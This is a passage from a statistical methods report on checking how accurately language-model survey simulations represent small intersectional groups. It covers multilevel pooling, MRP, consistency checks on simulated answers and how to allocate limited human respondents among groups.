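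The growth appeared in all 35 possible sets of three attributes, with a median of 2.9 times and a range of 2.1 to 4.6, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual attributes. A simulation that gave every group the general public's answers would therefore become less accurate as profiles included more attributes, even in a fully additive population.

### Evidence from health research

Health researchers study the same question using multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It measures how much outcomes differ between demographic strata, and how much of that difference single attributes explain. The sociologist Clare Evans proposed the intersectional version in 2015. According to *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, the epidemiologist Juan Merlo introduced the acronym.

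Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, demonstrate it on 33,000 simulated people in 384 strata, which they made by crossing sex, race, education, income and age. The analysis starts with a model that contains no attributes, only strata. A Dutch study, *Intersectional inequalities in mental health by education, income, gender, and age*, writes it as:

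yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the outcome for person i in stratum j, β₀ is the overall average, uⱼ is the stratum's difference from that average, and eᵢⱼ is the person's difference from their stratum. The variance partition coefficient is the share of all variation that lies between strata:

share between strata = variance of u / (variance of u + variance of e)

For yes/no outcomes, researchers conventionally set the variance of e to π²/3, or about 3.29, as *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and Intersectionality in Oral Health Care* explains. A variance of 0.99 between strata is then 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 3.29), or 23%, of the total. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, strata similarly accounted for 23.2% of the variation in whether people had a primary care provider. The other 77% was between people in the same stratum, so even a perfect estimate for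 a stratum would poorly predict any one member's outcome.

The researcher then adds a separate effect for each attribute and refits the model. The sum of these effects can't explain the remaining variance between strata. If that variance falls from 0.99 to 0.10, for example, additive effects account for 90% of the differences between strata. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that earlier MAIHDA research found additive effects account for most of these differences, which is consistent with their own results.

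In the primary care study, age alone explained 48.4% of the variation between strata, immigration status 17.8%, income 5.9%, race 5.1% and gender 5.0%. These add up to 82%. If the contributions don't overlap, about 18% is left for interactions, and that 18% is about 4% of all variation between people.

MAIHDA pulls estimates based on few people towards the values predicted from the rest of the data. This removes much of the noise, but it can also cause the model to miss a small stratum with a real interaction. In the tutorial's simulated data, average blood sugar readings ranged from 23.5 to 53.8 across strata, while the model's estimates ranged only from 34.2 to 48.1.

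Adding attributes doesn't always make strata more distinctive. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, found no significant relationship between the number of strata and the share of variation that lay between strata, using a survey of more than 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations. Extra attributes can separate groups only if they matter for the outcome, and the attributes that matter for health or violence may combine differently in answers to opinion questions.

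### Interactions in voting

Voting provides some of the clearest evidence that the effects of separate identities don't simply add up. *Deep Interactions with MRP* (Ghitza and Gelman, 2013) estimated turnout and vote choice in the 2004 and 2008 American presidential elections for small groups defined by several demographic and geographic characteristics. It used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which combines information from related groups and then weights the results to population counts. The paper's version of MRP lets the effect of one characteristic depend on several others.

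*Wanna know what happened in 2016?* (Gelman, 2018), a later analysis of the 2012 and 2016 elections, reports that the gap between men's and women's votes in 2016 was larger among older people. In most states, it was also larger at the lowest and highest levels of education than in between. If age, education and gender had purely additive effects, the gender gap would be the same size at every age and every level of education.

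Estimates for particular groups are less certain than these broad patterns. FORRT's *Deep Interactions with MRP*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the work on 2004 and 2008. That attempt found the same general relationship between income and voting, but different results in some states.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest that deep interactions could matter for predicting individuals while group averages stay nearly additive. This doesn't fully explain why the two studies conflict, because Ghitza and Gelman also estimated group averages. A better explanation is that Ghitza and Gelman studied only turnout and vote choice and included geography, whereas Rennard and Xypolopoulos pooled questions on 15 topics and had no geographic attribute.

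### Interactions in safety ratings

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) studied human raters, the people a judging model would replace. They collected ratings from 252 people in the United States and India on 1,340 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation.

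Homan and colleagues compared two statistical models. In the additive model, race, gender, age and education each had a separate effect. In the intersectional model, the effects of gender, age and education could differ by race. The intersectional model predicted ratings only slightly better. On a measure that sums the log probabilities given to ratings outside the fitted data, it scored −47,349, compared with −47,374 for the additive model. Over up to 101,286 ratings, that difference means the intersectional model gave the rating people chose a probability about 0.03% higher on average. The researchers describe the two models' predictive power as roughly the same.

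Interactions could exist despite this near tie, because both models include a separate baseline for each rater, and raters gave about 400 ratings each on average. Once a model has estimated how strict a particular South Asian woman is, adding the interaction between race and gender improves its predictions for her only a little. The interactions would matter much more for predicting a rater whose ratings weren't used to fit the model.

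The estimated gender differences vary by race. In the table, positive figures mean women were more likely than men of the same race to rate a conversation unsafe. One unit is the standard deviation of the random variation in a single rating.

| Race or ethnicity | Raters | Women compared with men | Difference from the White gender gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | +0.24 | |
| South Asian | 46 | +0.69 | +0.45 (−0.14 to +1.04) |
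| East Asian | 24 | −0.52 | −0.77 (−1.46 to −0.08) |
| Black | 30 | −0.04 | −0.29 (−1.02 to +0.45) |
| Latine | 36 | +0.21 | −0.03 (−0.67 to +0.63) |
| Indigenous | 10 | +0.37 | +0.13 (−1.08 to +1.33) |

Homan and colleagues call the effects for South Asian and East Asian women strong, but only the East Asian interval excludes zero. They estimated seven interactions between race and gender, including those for multiracial and other raters. If the estimates were independent and there were no real interactions, at least one interval would exclude zero by chance about 30% of the time. Adding more conversations wouldn't help much, because all the evidence about East Asian women comes from the women among 24 raters.

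Differences between South Asian raters and others may also partly reflect where people live, because the models have no separate effect for country. The first two rounds of ratings included people in India, while the third included only people in the United States.

### Averages and particular questions

Survey answers can be additive on average even if some questions have large interactions. On a yes/no question, a 15-point interaction adds 2 × 0.15², or 0.045, to the expected squared distance if it is equally likely to go in either direction. If one in a hundred of Rennard and Xypolopoulos's comparisons had such an interaction, the average would rise by only 0.00045. The slight shortfall they measured was larger than that, so their results are compatible with more than 2,000 large interactions among the 236,752 comparisons. The apparent reversal of the gender gap among Black respondents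 on climate change could be one of these, if it is real.

Additive predictions are therefore more reliable for a simulation's average error over a whole survey than for its error on a single question. They are also more reliable for general attitudes than for questions about issues that particularly affect people at one intersection, such as a policy on maternity care for Black women.

Safety ratings may depart from additivity more often because each one concerns a specific piece of content. In one conversation, a user invited the chatbot to look for "the lynching tree". Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Race would presumably matter much less for a conversation about medical misinformation. Homan and colleagues also estimated that Indigenous raters' chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign content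 to 53% for extreme content, while White raters' chance changed by only 11 percentage points. The size of this difference is very uncertain because there were only ten Indigenous raters.

The way the researchers combined ratings could also create interactions. Each person judged a conversation on 16 to 24 aspects of safety, and a single "unsafe" answer made the overall rating unsafe. Suppose being a woman and being South Asian each make a rater more likely to object to the same insult. A South Asian woman who objects for both reasons still gives only one unsafe rating, so the combined effect will be smaller than the sum. Opinion surveys usually avoid this problem by recording each answer separately.

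### Additive answers and lived experience

Evans and colleagues argue that additive survey answers are not evidence against Crenshaw's account of intersectionality, which concerns people's experiences and the systems that produce them. An interaction in a regression concerns the effect on one measured outcome. A missing interaction, they write, "neither proves nor disproves the existence of intersectional experiences". Rennard and Xypolopoulos take the same position on their own results.

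For example, employers might discriminate against Black women in ways that neither Black men nor White women experience. Black women might still report exactly the level of trust in employers that the separate figures for race and gender predict.

Researchers also disagree about what MAIHDA can show about intersectional disadvantage. According to *Understanding unequal ageing*, Lizotte and colleagues dispute the usual interpretation of the models, and Evans and colleagues call these concerns unfounded. Evans and colleagues do warn in their tutorial against reporting differences between strata without discussing their social causes, because readers may then mistake the effects of discrimination for innate differences between groups.

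## Can small groups be checked by borrowing information from larger ones?

Thirty Black Republicans are too few to show on their own whether a simulation is accurate for that group. But the same survey wave contains far more Black respondents and Republicans overall, and the simulation's errors for these larger groups are evidence about its likely error for the smaller one. Partial pooling combines this evidence with the thirty people's answers and weights each by how informative it is.

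### Working down from large groups

The researcher begins with the groups that have plenty of respondents. They measure the simulation's error for single attributes, use it to predict the error for each pair, and compare that prediction with the measured error. They then use the errors for single attributes and pairs to predict the errors for triples, and so on. Groups defined by more attributes have fewer respondents, so their measured errors are less reliable and the predictions matter more.

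The errors must keep their signs, so the researcher takes one answer option at a time and subtracts the human share from the simulated share. An error of +12 means that the simulated share is 12 percentage points too high. Total variation distance (TV) is never negative, so adding the TV for women to the TV for Black respondents gives nothing useful.

Sampling noise explains part of the difference between predicted and measured errors. Suppose the researcher has many pairs, each with 100 people, and a yes/no question that splits them evenly. Noise alone gives each measured error a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. If the measured errors vary around their predictions with a variance of 50, the other 25 comes from real interactions, which have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the total variance is close to 25, there is no sign of interactions at that depth.

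The accuracy of predictions for groups with enough people to check indicates how far to trust predictions for groups that are too small. This assumes that the small groups resemble the larger ones, which is doubtful for groups such as Black Republicans that are small because the combination is unusual.

### The error model

A multilevel model carries out these steps together. For Black Republicans, it has the form:

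measured error = μ + α(Black) + β(Republican) + γ + noise

Here μ is the simulation's overall error, α and β are the adjustments for the two attribute values, and γ is the interaction for this cell. The noise has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of the group choosing the option and n is the number of people in the cell.

If γ could take any value, the model would reproduce the measured error. To prevent this, the researcher assumes that the interactions of all cells come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. A small τ pulls each interaction strongly towards zero unless the cell has enough respondents to outweigh this pull. The researcher can treat the attribute terms in the same way, but they move much less because they are based on many more people. For triples, the researcher adds a term for each pair.

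This makes the problem much smaller. The seven attributes in the earlier example produce 21,600 full cells but have only 31 values in total, and each respondent contributes to the estimates for seven of those values.

### One cell worked through

Suppose Black Republicans are evenly split on a yes/no question, and the human data come from thirty people but are worth only 15 respondents after weighting. The measured error for the group is +12 points. The overall error is +3, the adjustment for Black respondents is −2 and the adjustment for Republicans is +3, so the predicted error is +4. Interactions have a standard deviation of 5 points.

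Herlihy and colleagues give the formulas for a simpler model that pulls every group towards one overall average. They work the same way when the prediction comes from attributes:

weight on the cell's own data = τ² / (τ² + sampling variance)

estimate = prediction + weight × (measured error − prediction)

standard deviation = √(weight × sampling variance)

With 15 people, the sampling variance is 0.25/15, or 167 squared percentage points. The weight is 25 ÷ (25 + 167), or 0.13. The estimate is 4 + 0.13 × 8, or about +5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.7.

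The pooled 95% interval runs from about −4 to +14, while the interval from the 15 people alone would run from −13 to +37. The pooled interval should be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats the prediction of +4 as exact.

Most of the added precision comes from the assumption about interactions. If the sample had no Black Republicans, the estimate would be +4 with a standard deviation of 5, so the 15 respondents barely change the result. The table shows how their influence would grow if there were more of them and the measured error stayed at +12.

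| People in the cell | Weight on their answers | Estimated error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13 | +5.0 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 0.33 | +6.7 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | +8.0 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 0.80 | +10.4 | 2.2 |

### Pooling errors or pooling answers

The error model can fail even if human views are additive, because the simulation's answers may not be. In an earlier example, 50% of a population supported a policy, as did 60% of young people, 45% of rural people and 55% of young rural people. Suppose a simulation gets the first three figures right but ignores place when it also receives age, so it answers 60% for young rural people. Its errors for the population and both single attributes are zero, so the error model predicts zero error for young rural people, but the simulation overestimates their support by 5 percentage points.

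Pooling the human answers avoids this. The larger groups' answers predict 55% support among young rural people, and subtracting that from the simulated 60% gives the correct error of 5 points. Only the human figure has to be predicted, because human answers are scarce, while simulated respondents are easy to generate for every cell.

As earlier sections explained, American survey answers are close to additive on average, while models tend to follow one identity in a pair. Pooling the human answers and comparing the result with the simulation therefore makes more sense for intersectional groups than pooling the errors.

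### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Pollsters already have a standard method for pooling human answers, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Howard Kim, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Gelman and Little, *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*. Their method uses the data to estimate how much to pool, instead of fixing the amount in advance. In 2004, Park, Gelman and Bafumi combined it with population counts to estimate opinion in each American state from national polls.

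The regression gives an estimate for every cell, including cells with no respondents. It usually works with the logarithm of the odds, which keeps estimates between 0% and 100%. Poststratification then combines the cells into larger groups according to their real size, with N as the number of people in each cell's population:

share in a stratum = Σ (N × cell estimate) / Σ N

Suppose the regression estimates 45% support among Black Republican men and 55% among Black Republican women, and men make up 60% of Black Republicans. The estimate for Black Republicans as a whole is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 55, or 49%. If the sample included 10 men and 20 women, weighting the two figures by sample size would give nearly 52%.

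Poststratification doesn't change the estimate when the researcher wants only one cell. It also requires population counts for every combination of attributes. The US census doesn't collect data on religion or party, so researchers must estimate counts involving those attributes from other surveys, which also have small cells.

MRP doesn't always help. Kim cites a 2013 comparison by Buttice and Highton across 89 issues, in which MRP's advantage depended on an adequate sample and on characteristics that predicted opinion well.

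### Structured regression for groups of 25 or fewer

Herlihy and colleagues developed a related method for the small groups in their diabetes data. It estimates how well a prediction system works for each group, but a researcher could also apply it to a simulation's errors or to human answers.

Their structured regression starts with the raw figure for each of the 32 cells. It predicts these figures using an indicator for each gender, age band and race, plus a separate indicator for every cell. The regression chooses the coefficients θ that minimise:

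Σ (prediction − raw figure)² / sampling variance + λ Σ |θ|

Dividing by the sampling variance gives small cells less influence. The second part penalises large coefficients. The cell indicators reproduce the raw figures exactly if λ is zero, while every cell gets the same average if λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues chose a value in between by repeatedly fitting the regression to nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the rest.

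This penalty, called the lasso, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It therefore drops the indicator for any cell whose own data are weak, so that cell's estimate depends only on its attributes. The multilevel model shrinks interactions but doesn't remove them.

To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues drew 20 samples of 5,000 from almost 74,000 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with the figures for all the admissions. Structured regression was much more accurate than calculating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. However, two older methods that ignore attributes and pull every group towards an overall average did nearly as well. Most of the improvement in these data therefore came from pulling noisy figures towards an average, and knowing which groups were related added little.

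The method's confidence intervals contained the true figures about as often as they should, but they were at most 20% narrower than those from separate calculations. This gain is much smaller than the one in the worked example, which assumed that τ was known exactly. A competing Bayesian method produced narrower intervals, but they too often failed to contain the true figures.

Herlihy and colleagues also used regression to test for interactions, and a second dataset shows how such a test can mislead. It contained 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, transcribed by five commercial speech recognition systems. When the researchers treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender in the error rates. After they averaged the error rates for each speaker, race and gender as separate effects explained the differences well, and the evidence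 of an interaction disappeared. A survey validation carries this risk when the same few people answer every question.

### Do the simulation's own answers add up?

In a human survey, the results for a group are always consistent with the results for its subgroups. If a researcher knows how many women in a sample belong to each racial group and how the women in each group answered, they can calculate the answers for all women. Simulated answers may be inconsistent because the researcher gets the answers for women and for Black women from separate prompts.

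Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, test for this, and call the property structural consistency. For any answer option, a consistent simulation should satisfy:

simulated share of women = Σ (cell's share of all women × simulated share in that cell)

The check needs population counts but no human answers to the question, so a researcher can run it on cells that no survey has covered.

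Li and colleagues used 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorised immigrants, giving the models profiles with zero to four attributes, and combined the answers using the survey's weights.

When profiles had up to three attributes, GPT-4's most common answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to obtain one. When the profiles also included religion, the most common answer became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, even though the population hadn't changed. About half of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second, so adding religion made the combined result less accurate. The largest Llama model showed the same reversal.

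A mismatch proves that at least one set of simulated answers is wrong, but not which one. A match proves very little, because a simulation that gives every group the same answer will always be consistent. Li and colleagues found such a case in the immigration question. The results were more consistent than for abortion, but GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models put over 95% of the probability on one option in nearly all of the 395 groups. In the human data, only about 30% of the groups were that uniform, and even that figure is probably too high, because the survey averaged 16 people per group and any group with a single respondent counts as unanimous.

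An inconsistent simulation also undermines the use of large groups to validate small ones. If GPT-4's answer for women comes from a prompt that mentions only sex, the accuracy of that answer is poor evidence about the accuracy of answers to prompts that also mention race, education and religion. The researcher can avoid this by simulating the most specific groups of interest and adding up those answers to get the figures for every larger group.

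### A tournament of ten methods

Kim tested how well pooling recovers human answers when few people are available. The study divided the 8,675 people in the 2024 wave of the Korea Media Panel Survey into 14 cells by sex and seven age bands. The main comparison covered six yes/no questions about media use, such as whether someone uses social networks or pays for content. Kim used ten methods to estimate each cell's answers from samples of 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 people, with 200 samples of each size, and scored the estimates against the full wave. Kim preregistered the methods and the rules for comparing them.

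MRP was the best of the methods that used only the sample. With 50 respondents, its estimates were wrong by an average of 8.8 points, compared with 13.0 for direct estimation, which uses each cell's own answers. With 800 respondents, the errors were 3.0 and 4.7 points. Kim had predicted that direct estimation would catch up between 200 and 400 respondents, but it never did.

With 100 respondents, or about seven per cell, MRP was as accurate as direct estimation would be with about 384. The figure of 384 is approximate because it comes from a curve fitted to five average errors. Kim had also seen results for samples of 100 in a pilot before registering the study, but the advantage was similar at the other sample sizes, where direct estimation would have needed 3.4 to 4.1 times as many respondents.

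Kim then removed each cell from the sample in turn and used the methods to estimate it without any of its members. Kim also tested whether synthetic respondents could replace the missing members, using answers from Gemini and EXAONE, a Korean language model, which had each played about 8,000 people. The table shows the average errors in percentage points for the missing cells.

| Method | 50 people | 200 people | 800 people |
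|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone in the sample | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| EXAONE answers as a fixed prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| EXAONE answers corrected for bias | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| MRP with EXAONE answers as a covariate | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| MRP with Gemini answers as a covariate | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

As a fixed prior, the synthetic answers were worse than giving the missing cell everyone else's average. A prior is the estimate that a method starts with before it sees a cell's data. If the synthetic share is p₀ and the method gives it the weight of κ respondents, then a cell with n real respondents, y of whom said yes, gets this estimate:

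estimate = (y + κp₀) / (n + κ)

When the cell has no respondents, y and n are both zero and the estimate is p₀. Data from other cells can't improve it. This is also true if p₀ comes from an earlier survey, although such a survey may be a much better starting point. In Kim's data, using the previous year's full survey unchanged gave an error of only 3.7 points.

The synthetic share enters the regression as a covariate, alongside sex and age. The regression uses the observed cells to estimate how closely differences between synthetic cells match differences between real ones. If a simulation overstates everyone's media use by the same amount on the regression's scale, the intercept absorbs the error and the differences between cells remain useful. This is probably why Gemini's answers improved MRP so much even though its raw figures for the missing cells were off by almost 14 points.

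Kim built this combined method after seeing the tournament results, so the evidence that it works is exploratory. The benefit also depended on the language model. EXAONE's answers reduced the error by less than a point and gave no clear advantage over a stronger version of MRP that allowed sex and age to interact. Gemini's answers still improved on that version with samples of up to 400.

MRP's uncertainty estimates were too low. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true share 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. The intervals narrowed as the sample grew, but the errors from the model's assumptions remained. In samples of 100, coverage fell to 68% among the quarter of cells closest to 0% or 100%. Some of the shortfall may have arisen because the model used unweighted answers while the true shares were weighted.

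Kim's test was also easier than most intersectional validations. It had 14 cells, each defined by sex and age band, and removing the women of one age band still left the men of the same age. Media use depends heavily on age, which the model included. For a cell defined by four or five attributes, the groups available to borrow information from would be less closely related, and answers to opinion questions may depend on attributes that the survey didn't record.

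### Correcting a simulation from a few measured cells

An experiment in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* uses even less human information. It covers 30 cells from a large American election survey and a question about 13 recent life events, such as visiting an emergency room. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash estimated how likely people in each cell were to have experienced each event.

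The raw estimates were worse than using the national figures for every cell. But they ranked the cells reasonably well, with a median correlation of 0.79 for Claude and 0.86 for Gemini between simulated and human differences. The main problem was that estimates for a given event tended to err in the same direction in every cell. The correction therefore measures the average error for each event in a few "anchor" cells and subtracts it from the estimates for the remaining cells. This amounts to estimating only μ in the error model, separately for each event.

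| Anchor cells | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | National figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

The figures are average errors, in percentage points, for the cells that weren't anchors. Gemini beat the national figures with one anchor cell, and Claude did so with five or fewer. This supports Kim's finding that simulated differences between groups can be useful even when the simulated levels are wrong.

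The evidence is preliminary. The analysis wasn't planned in advance, and the cells were chosen to cover a wide range of differences, which probably inflates the correlations. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't compare the correction with MRP or any other multilevel model. Its author works for a company with a commercial interest in synthetic panels.

Corrections can also make estimates less accurate, because they add noise from the human sample. *Beyond the Mean* used a pilot of 74 South Koreans to correct simulated ratings of false claims about COVID-19, on a scale from 1 to 4. Correction moved the average of the most biased simulation from 1.77 to 2.12, closer to the true average of 2.04, but it moved a simulation that was already close from 2.02 to 2.11. Kim similarly found that correcting the previous year's survey with 100 new respondents raised the error for missing cells from 3.7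 to 5.6 points. Correction became worthwhile only with much larger samples.

### The cell that pooling hides

Pooling treats a surprising result in a small cell as mostly noise. That assumption is usually right, which is why pooling improves the average estimate. But if the simulation fails for one intersection in a way that its errors for related groups don't predict, pooling will remove most of the evidence of that failure.

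In the worked example, the attributes predict an error of +4 and the model assumes that interactions have a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows the average result over repeated samples of 15 people if the cell's real interaction is larger than 5 points.

| Real interaction | Real error | Average pooled estimate | How often the 95% interval contains the real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | +4.0 | over 99% |
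| +5 | +9 | +4.7 | over 99% |
| +10 | +14 | +5.3 | 60% |
| +15 | +19 | +6.0 | 1% |
| +20 | +24 | +6.6 | almost never |

If the real error were 24 points, the pooled estimate would usually fall within a tolerance of 10, making the simulation look acceptable. A test on the 15 people's raw answers would have a 46% chance of detecting an error at the usual 5% threshold. After pooling, the interval would exclude zero only about 7% of the time.

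If the model's assumptions are correct, the intervals still have 95% coverage on average across all cells. But the misses fall on the cells with the largest interactions, which are the most important ones to find in an intersectional validation. Kim's results show a similar gap between average and worst performance. With 800 respondents and no cells removed, MRP's average error was 3.0 points, but its worst cell was off by 19.5. Direct estimation's worst cell was off by 27.1, so abandoning pooling wouldn't have solved the problem.

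One option is to allow for larger interactions. If the researcher raises their assumed standard deviation from 5 to 15 points, the cell's own data get a weight of 0.57. For a real error of +24, the average estimate then rises to about +15, and the interval runs from −4 to +35, which includes the real error. However, the intervals for all the small cells, including those with no interaction, become about twice as wide.

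Estimating the spread from the data may not widen the prior much. If one cell in a hundred has an extra interaction of 20 points, the variance of interactions rises only from 25 to 29, and their standard deviation from 5 to 5.4. The model could instead assume that most interactions are small but a few are very large. That would keep the estimate for an unusual cell with several hundred respondents from being pulled too far toward the prediction, but it would do little for a cell of 15. Noise and ordinary interactions in a cell that small have a combined standard deviation of about 14 points, so a measured error 20 points above the prediction is not especially surprising.

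Another reply is to test the predictions on cells that have enough respondents. The researcher removes one of these cells at a time, predicts it from the rest and compares the prediction with its members' real answers. If the differences are larger than sampling noise and the assumed interactions can explain, the model is pooling too strongly or lacks an important term. When Kim added an interaction between sex and age to MRP and allowed neighbouring age bands to inform each other, the error for missing cells fell from 11.1 to 9.9 points with samples of 50. The researcher should look at each difference as well as the average, because one badly predicted cell barely changes the average.

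Such tests can show that pooling works for large cells, but small cells may be different. The only direct way to check a particular small cell is to recruit more of its members.

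## Which groups should a limited number of human respondents be spent on?

A researcher who can afford a thousand respondents but has thousands of groups must leave most of the groups unchecked. The best way to divide the respondents among groups depends on whether the researcher most needs an accurate figure for the whole population, an accurate figure for each group, or a correct decision based on some of these figures.

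### Dividing a thousand people between four cells

Proportional sampling gives each cell the same share of the sample as it has of the population. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, also takes into account how much a cell's members disagree. It samples people from each cell in proportion to W × σ, where W is the cell's share of the population and σ is the standard deviation of its members' answers. If every interview costs the same, no other division estimates the population average more precisely. Equal allocation takes the same number of people from every cell.

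In this invented example, four groups make up 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of a population. On a yes/no question, 90% of the 8% group say yes, and each of the other groups is evenly split.

| Rule | People from each cell, largest to smallest | Margin of error for the population | Margin of error for the smallest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 700, 200, 80, 20 | ±3.0 points | ±22 points |
| Neyman | 723, 207, 49, 21 | ±3.0 points | ±21 points |
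| Compromise | 525, 280, 106, 89 | ±3.3 points | ±10 points |
| Equal | 250 each | ±4.5 points | ±6 points |

Neyman allocation hardly differs from proportional sampling here, because the standard deviation of a yes/no answer falls only from 0.5 to 0.3 as support rises from 50% to 90%. Both give the smallest group about twenty respondents, too few to check a simulation. Equal allocation makes the estimate for that group more than three times as precise, but widens the margin of error for the whole population by half. A compromise is to allocate respondents in proportion to √W × σ, where W is a group's share of the population and σ is the standard deviation of its answers. Compared with Neyman allocation, this halves the smallest group's margin of error and adds only 0.3 percentage points to the population's.

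All of these rules are versions of one formula, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, derived for dividing respondents between survey questions. Applied to cells, it is:

people from a cell ∝ √(w × A / c)

Here w is how much a precise figure for the cell matters, A is the variance of its members' answers, and c is the cost of one respondent. Setting w to W² gives Neyman allocation, which becomes proportional sampling if A is the same in every cell. Setting w to W gives the compromise, and using the same w for every cell gives each cell roughly the same number of respondents. A cell with a w of zero gets no respondents.

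Proportional sampling gives a squared error for the 70% cell 1,225 times the weight of the same error for the 2% cell, even though it may look neutral. The cost term also reduces the number of respondents from rare groups. A group that costs four times as much to recruit as an otherwise similar group gets half as many respondents.

### How simulated answers change the allocation

When a researcher has a simulated answer for each respondent as well as a human one, A can be smaller than the variance of the human answers. Ye and Yoganarasimhan call it the "rectification difficulty" and define it as:

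A = variance of (human answer − λ × simulated answer)

The researcher chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to minimize this variance. A simulation's accuracy is a poor guide to how many human respondents it can save. If the simulated answers are too high by the same amount for everyone, A is zero and a few people are enough to correct them. If the simulation gives everyone the true population average, its overall figure is exactly right, but A is no smaller than before.

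Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model on past surveys to predict A from the wording of a question, then used the predictions to decide how many people should answer each new question. This reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% in a set of digital twins and 10.5% in an American election survey, compared with giving every question the same number of people and ignoring the simulation. Most of the gain came from moving respondents between questions, since adding the simulated answers without moving anyone reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. The best λ was zero for 26 of 68 questions in the first dataset and 40 of 133 in the second.

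An improvement of 11.4% would make thirty Black Republicans about as informative as 34, which is useful but still too few. Even that improvement may not be possible within a single cell. If the profiles contain only the attributes that define the cell, every member has the same prompt, so their simulated answers differ only at random and λ should be zero. The simulation can reduce A only if the profiles also contain details that differ among Black Republicans.

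The same respondents' answers may also be used to fine-tune a model or to correct its output afterwards. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) considers how to divide answers between these two uses, and points out that using all of them for fine-tuning rules out an effective correction.

### When a decision depends on the answer

The formula so far gives weight to precision in every cell, even where a more precise estimate would change nothing. Suppose an organisation will adopt a policy for a group only if more than 50% of its members support it. Pooled estimates give the following figures for two cells, and the researcher judges that a wrong decision about cell X would be ten times as harmful as one about the other cell.

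| | Cell X | Cell Y |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated support | 62% | 53% |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 5 points | 8 points |
| Distance from 50%, in standard deviations | 2.4 | 0.375 |
| Chance that support is really below 50% | 0.8% | 35% |
| Cost of a wrong decision | 10 | 1 |
| Expected loss (chance × cost) | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Even with the tenfold cost, cell Y has more than four times the expected loss of cell X.

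This comparison depends heavily on the standard deviations, and pooling methods can understate them. In Kim's Korean test, MRP's 95% intervals contained the true share only 82% of the time with 800 respondents. If the errors were normal, the intervals would have to be about 1.46 times as wide to reach 95%. Widening the uncertainty for both cells by that factor raises the chance of a wrong decision to 5% for X and 40% for Y. Cell X then has the higher expected loss, 0.50 compared with 0.40 for Y.

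But expected loss is only an upper limit on the value of new respondents, because their answers matter only if they could change the decision. With the original standard deviations, fifty people from cell Y would lower the chance of a wrong decision from 35% to about 21%. Fifty people from cell X would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing the estimate below 50%, so they would almost certainly not change the decision. With the wider standard deviations, fifty people would still reduce the expected loss several times more in Y than in X. The value of the next fifty respondents is a better basis for allocation than expected loss alone, and in this example it is also less sensitive to standard deviations that are too small.

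### Deciding whether a reply is harmful

A developer can use the same reasoning with simulated raters. Suppose the developer wants to remove chatbot replies that most members of a particular group would call harmful, and leaving a harmful reply is four times as bad as removing a harmless one. If p is the chance that most members would call a reply harmful, the expected loss is 4p for leaving it and 1 − p for removing it, so the developer should remove any reply for which p is above 20%.

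The table assumes that each estimate of the share calling a reply harmful has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Estimated share calling it harmful | Chance that a majority would | Best decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | leave | 0.01 |
| 40% | 16% | leave | 0.63 |
| 50% | 50% | remove | 0.50 |
| 70% | 98% | remove | 0.02 |

The reply estimated at 40% has the highest expected loss, although the majority's view is most uncertain for the reply estimated at 50%. A developer who sent only evenly split cases to human raters would miss replies where the main risk is leaving harm in place.

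*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) tested nine models on a similar task. The models took the role of a man or a woman and rated how harmful a claim might be to specific groups, to help fact-checkers decide which claims to examine first. On abortion claims, the gap between women's and men's ratings was 1.2 to 1.9 points smaller in six models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 3, than among human raters, on a six-point scale. Three versions of the older GPT-3.5 instead exaggerated gender differences on less divisive topics, such as entertainment.

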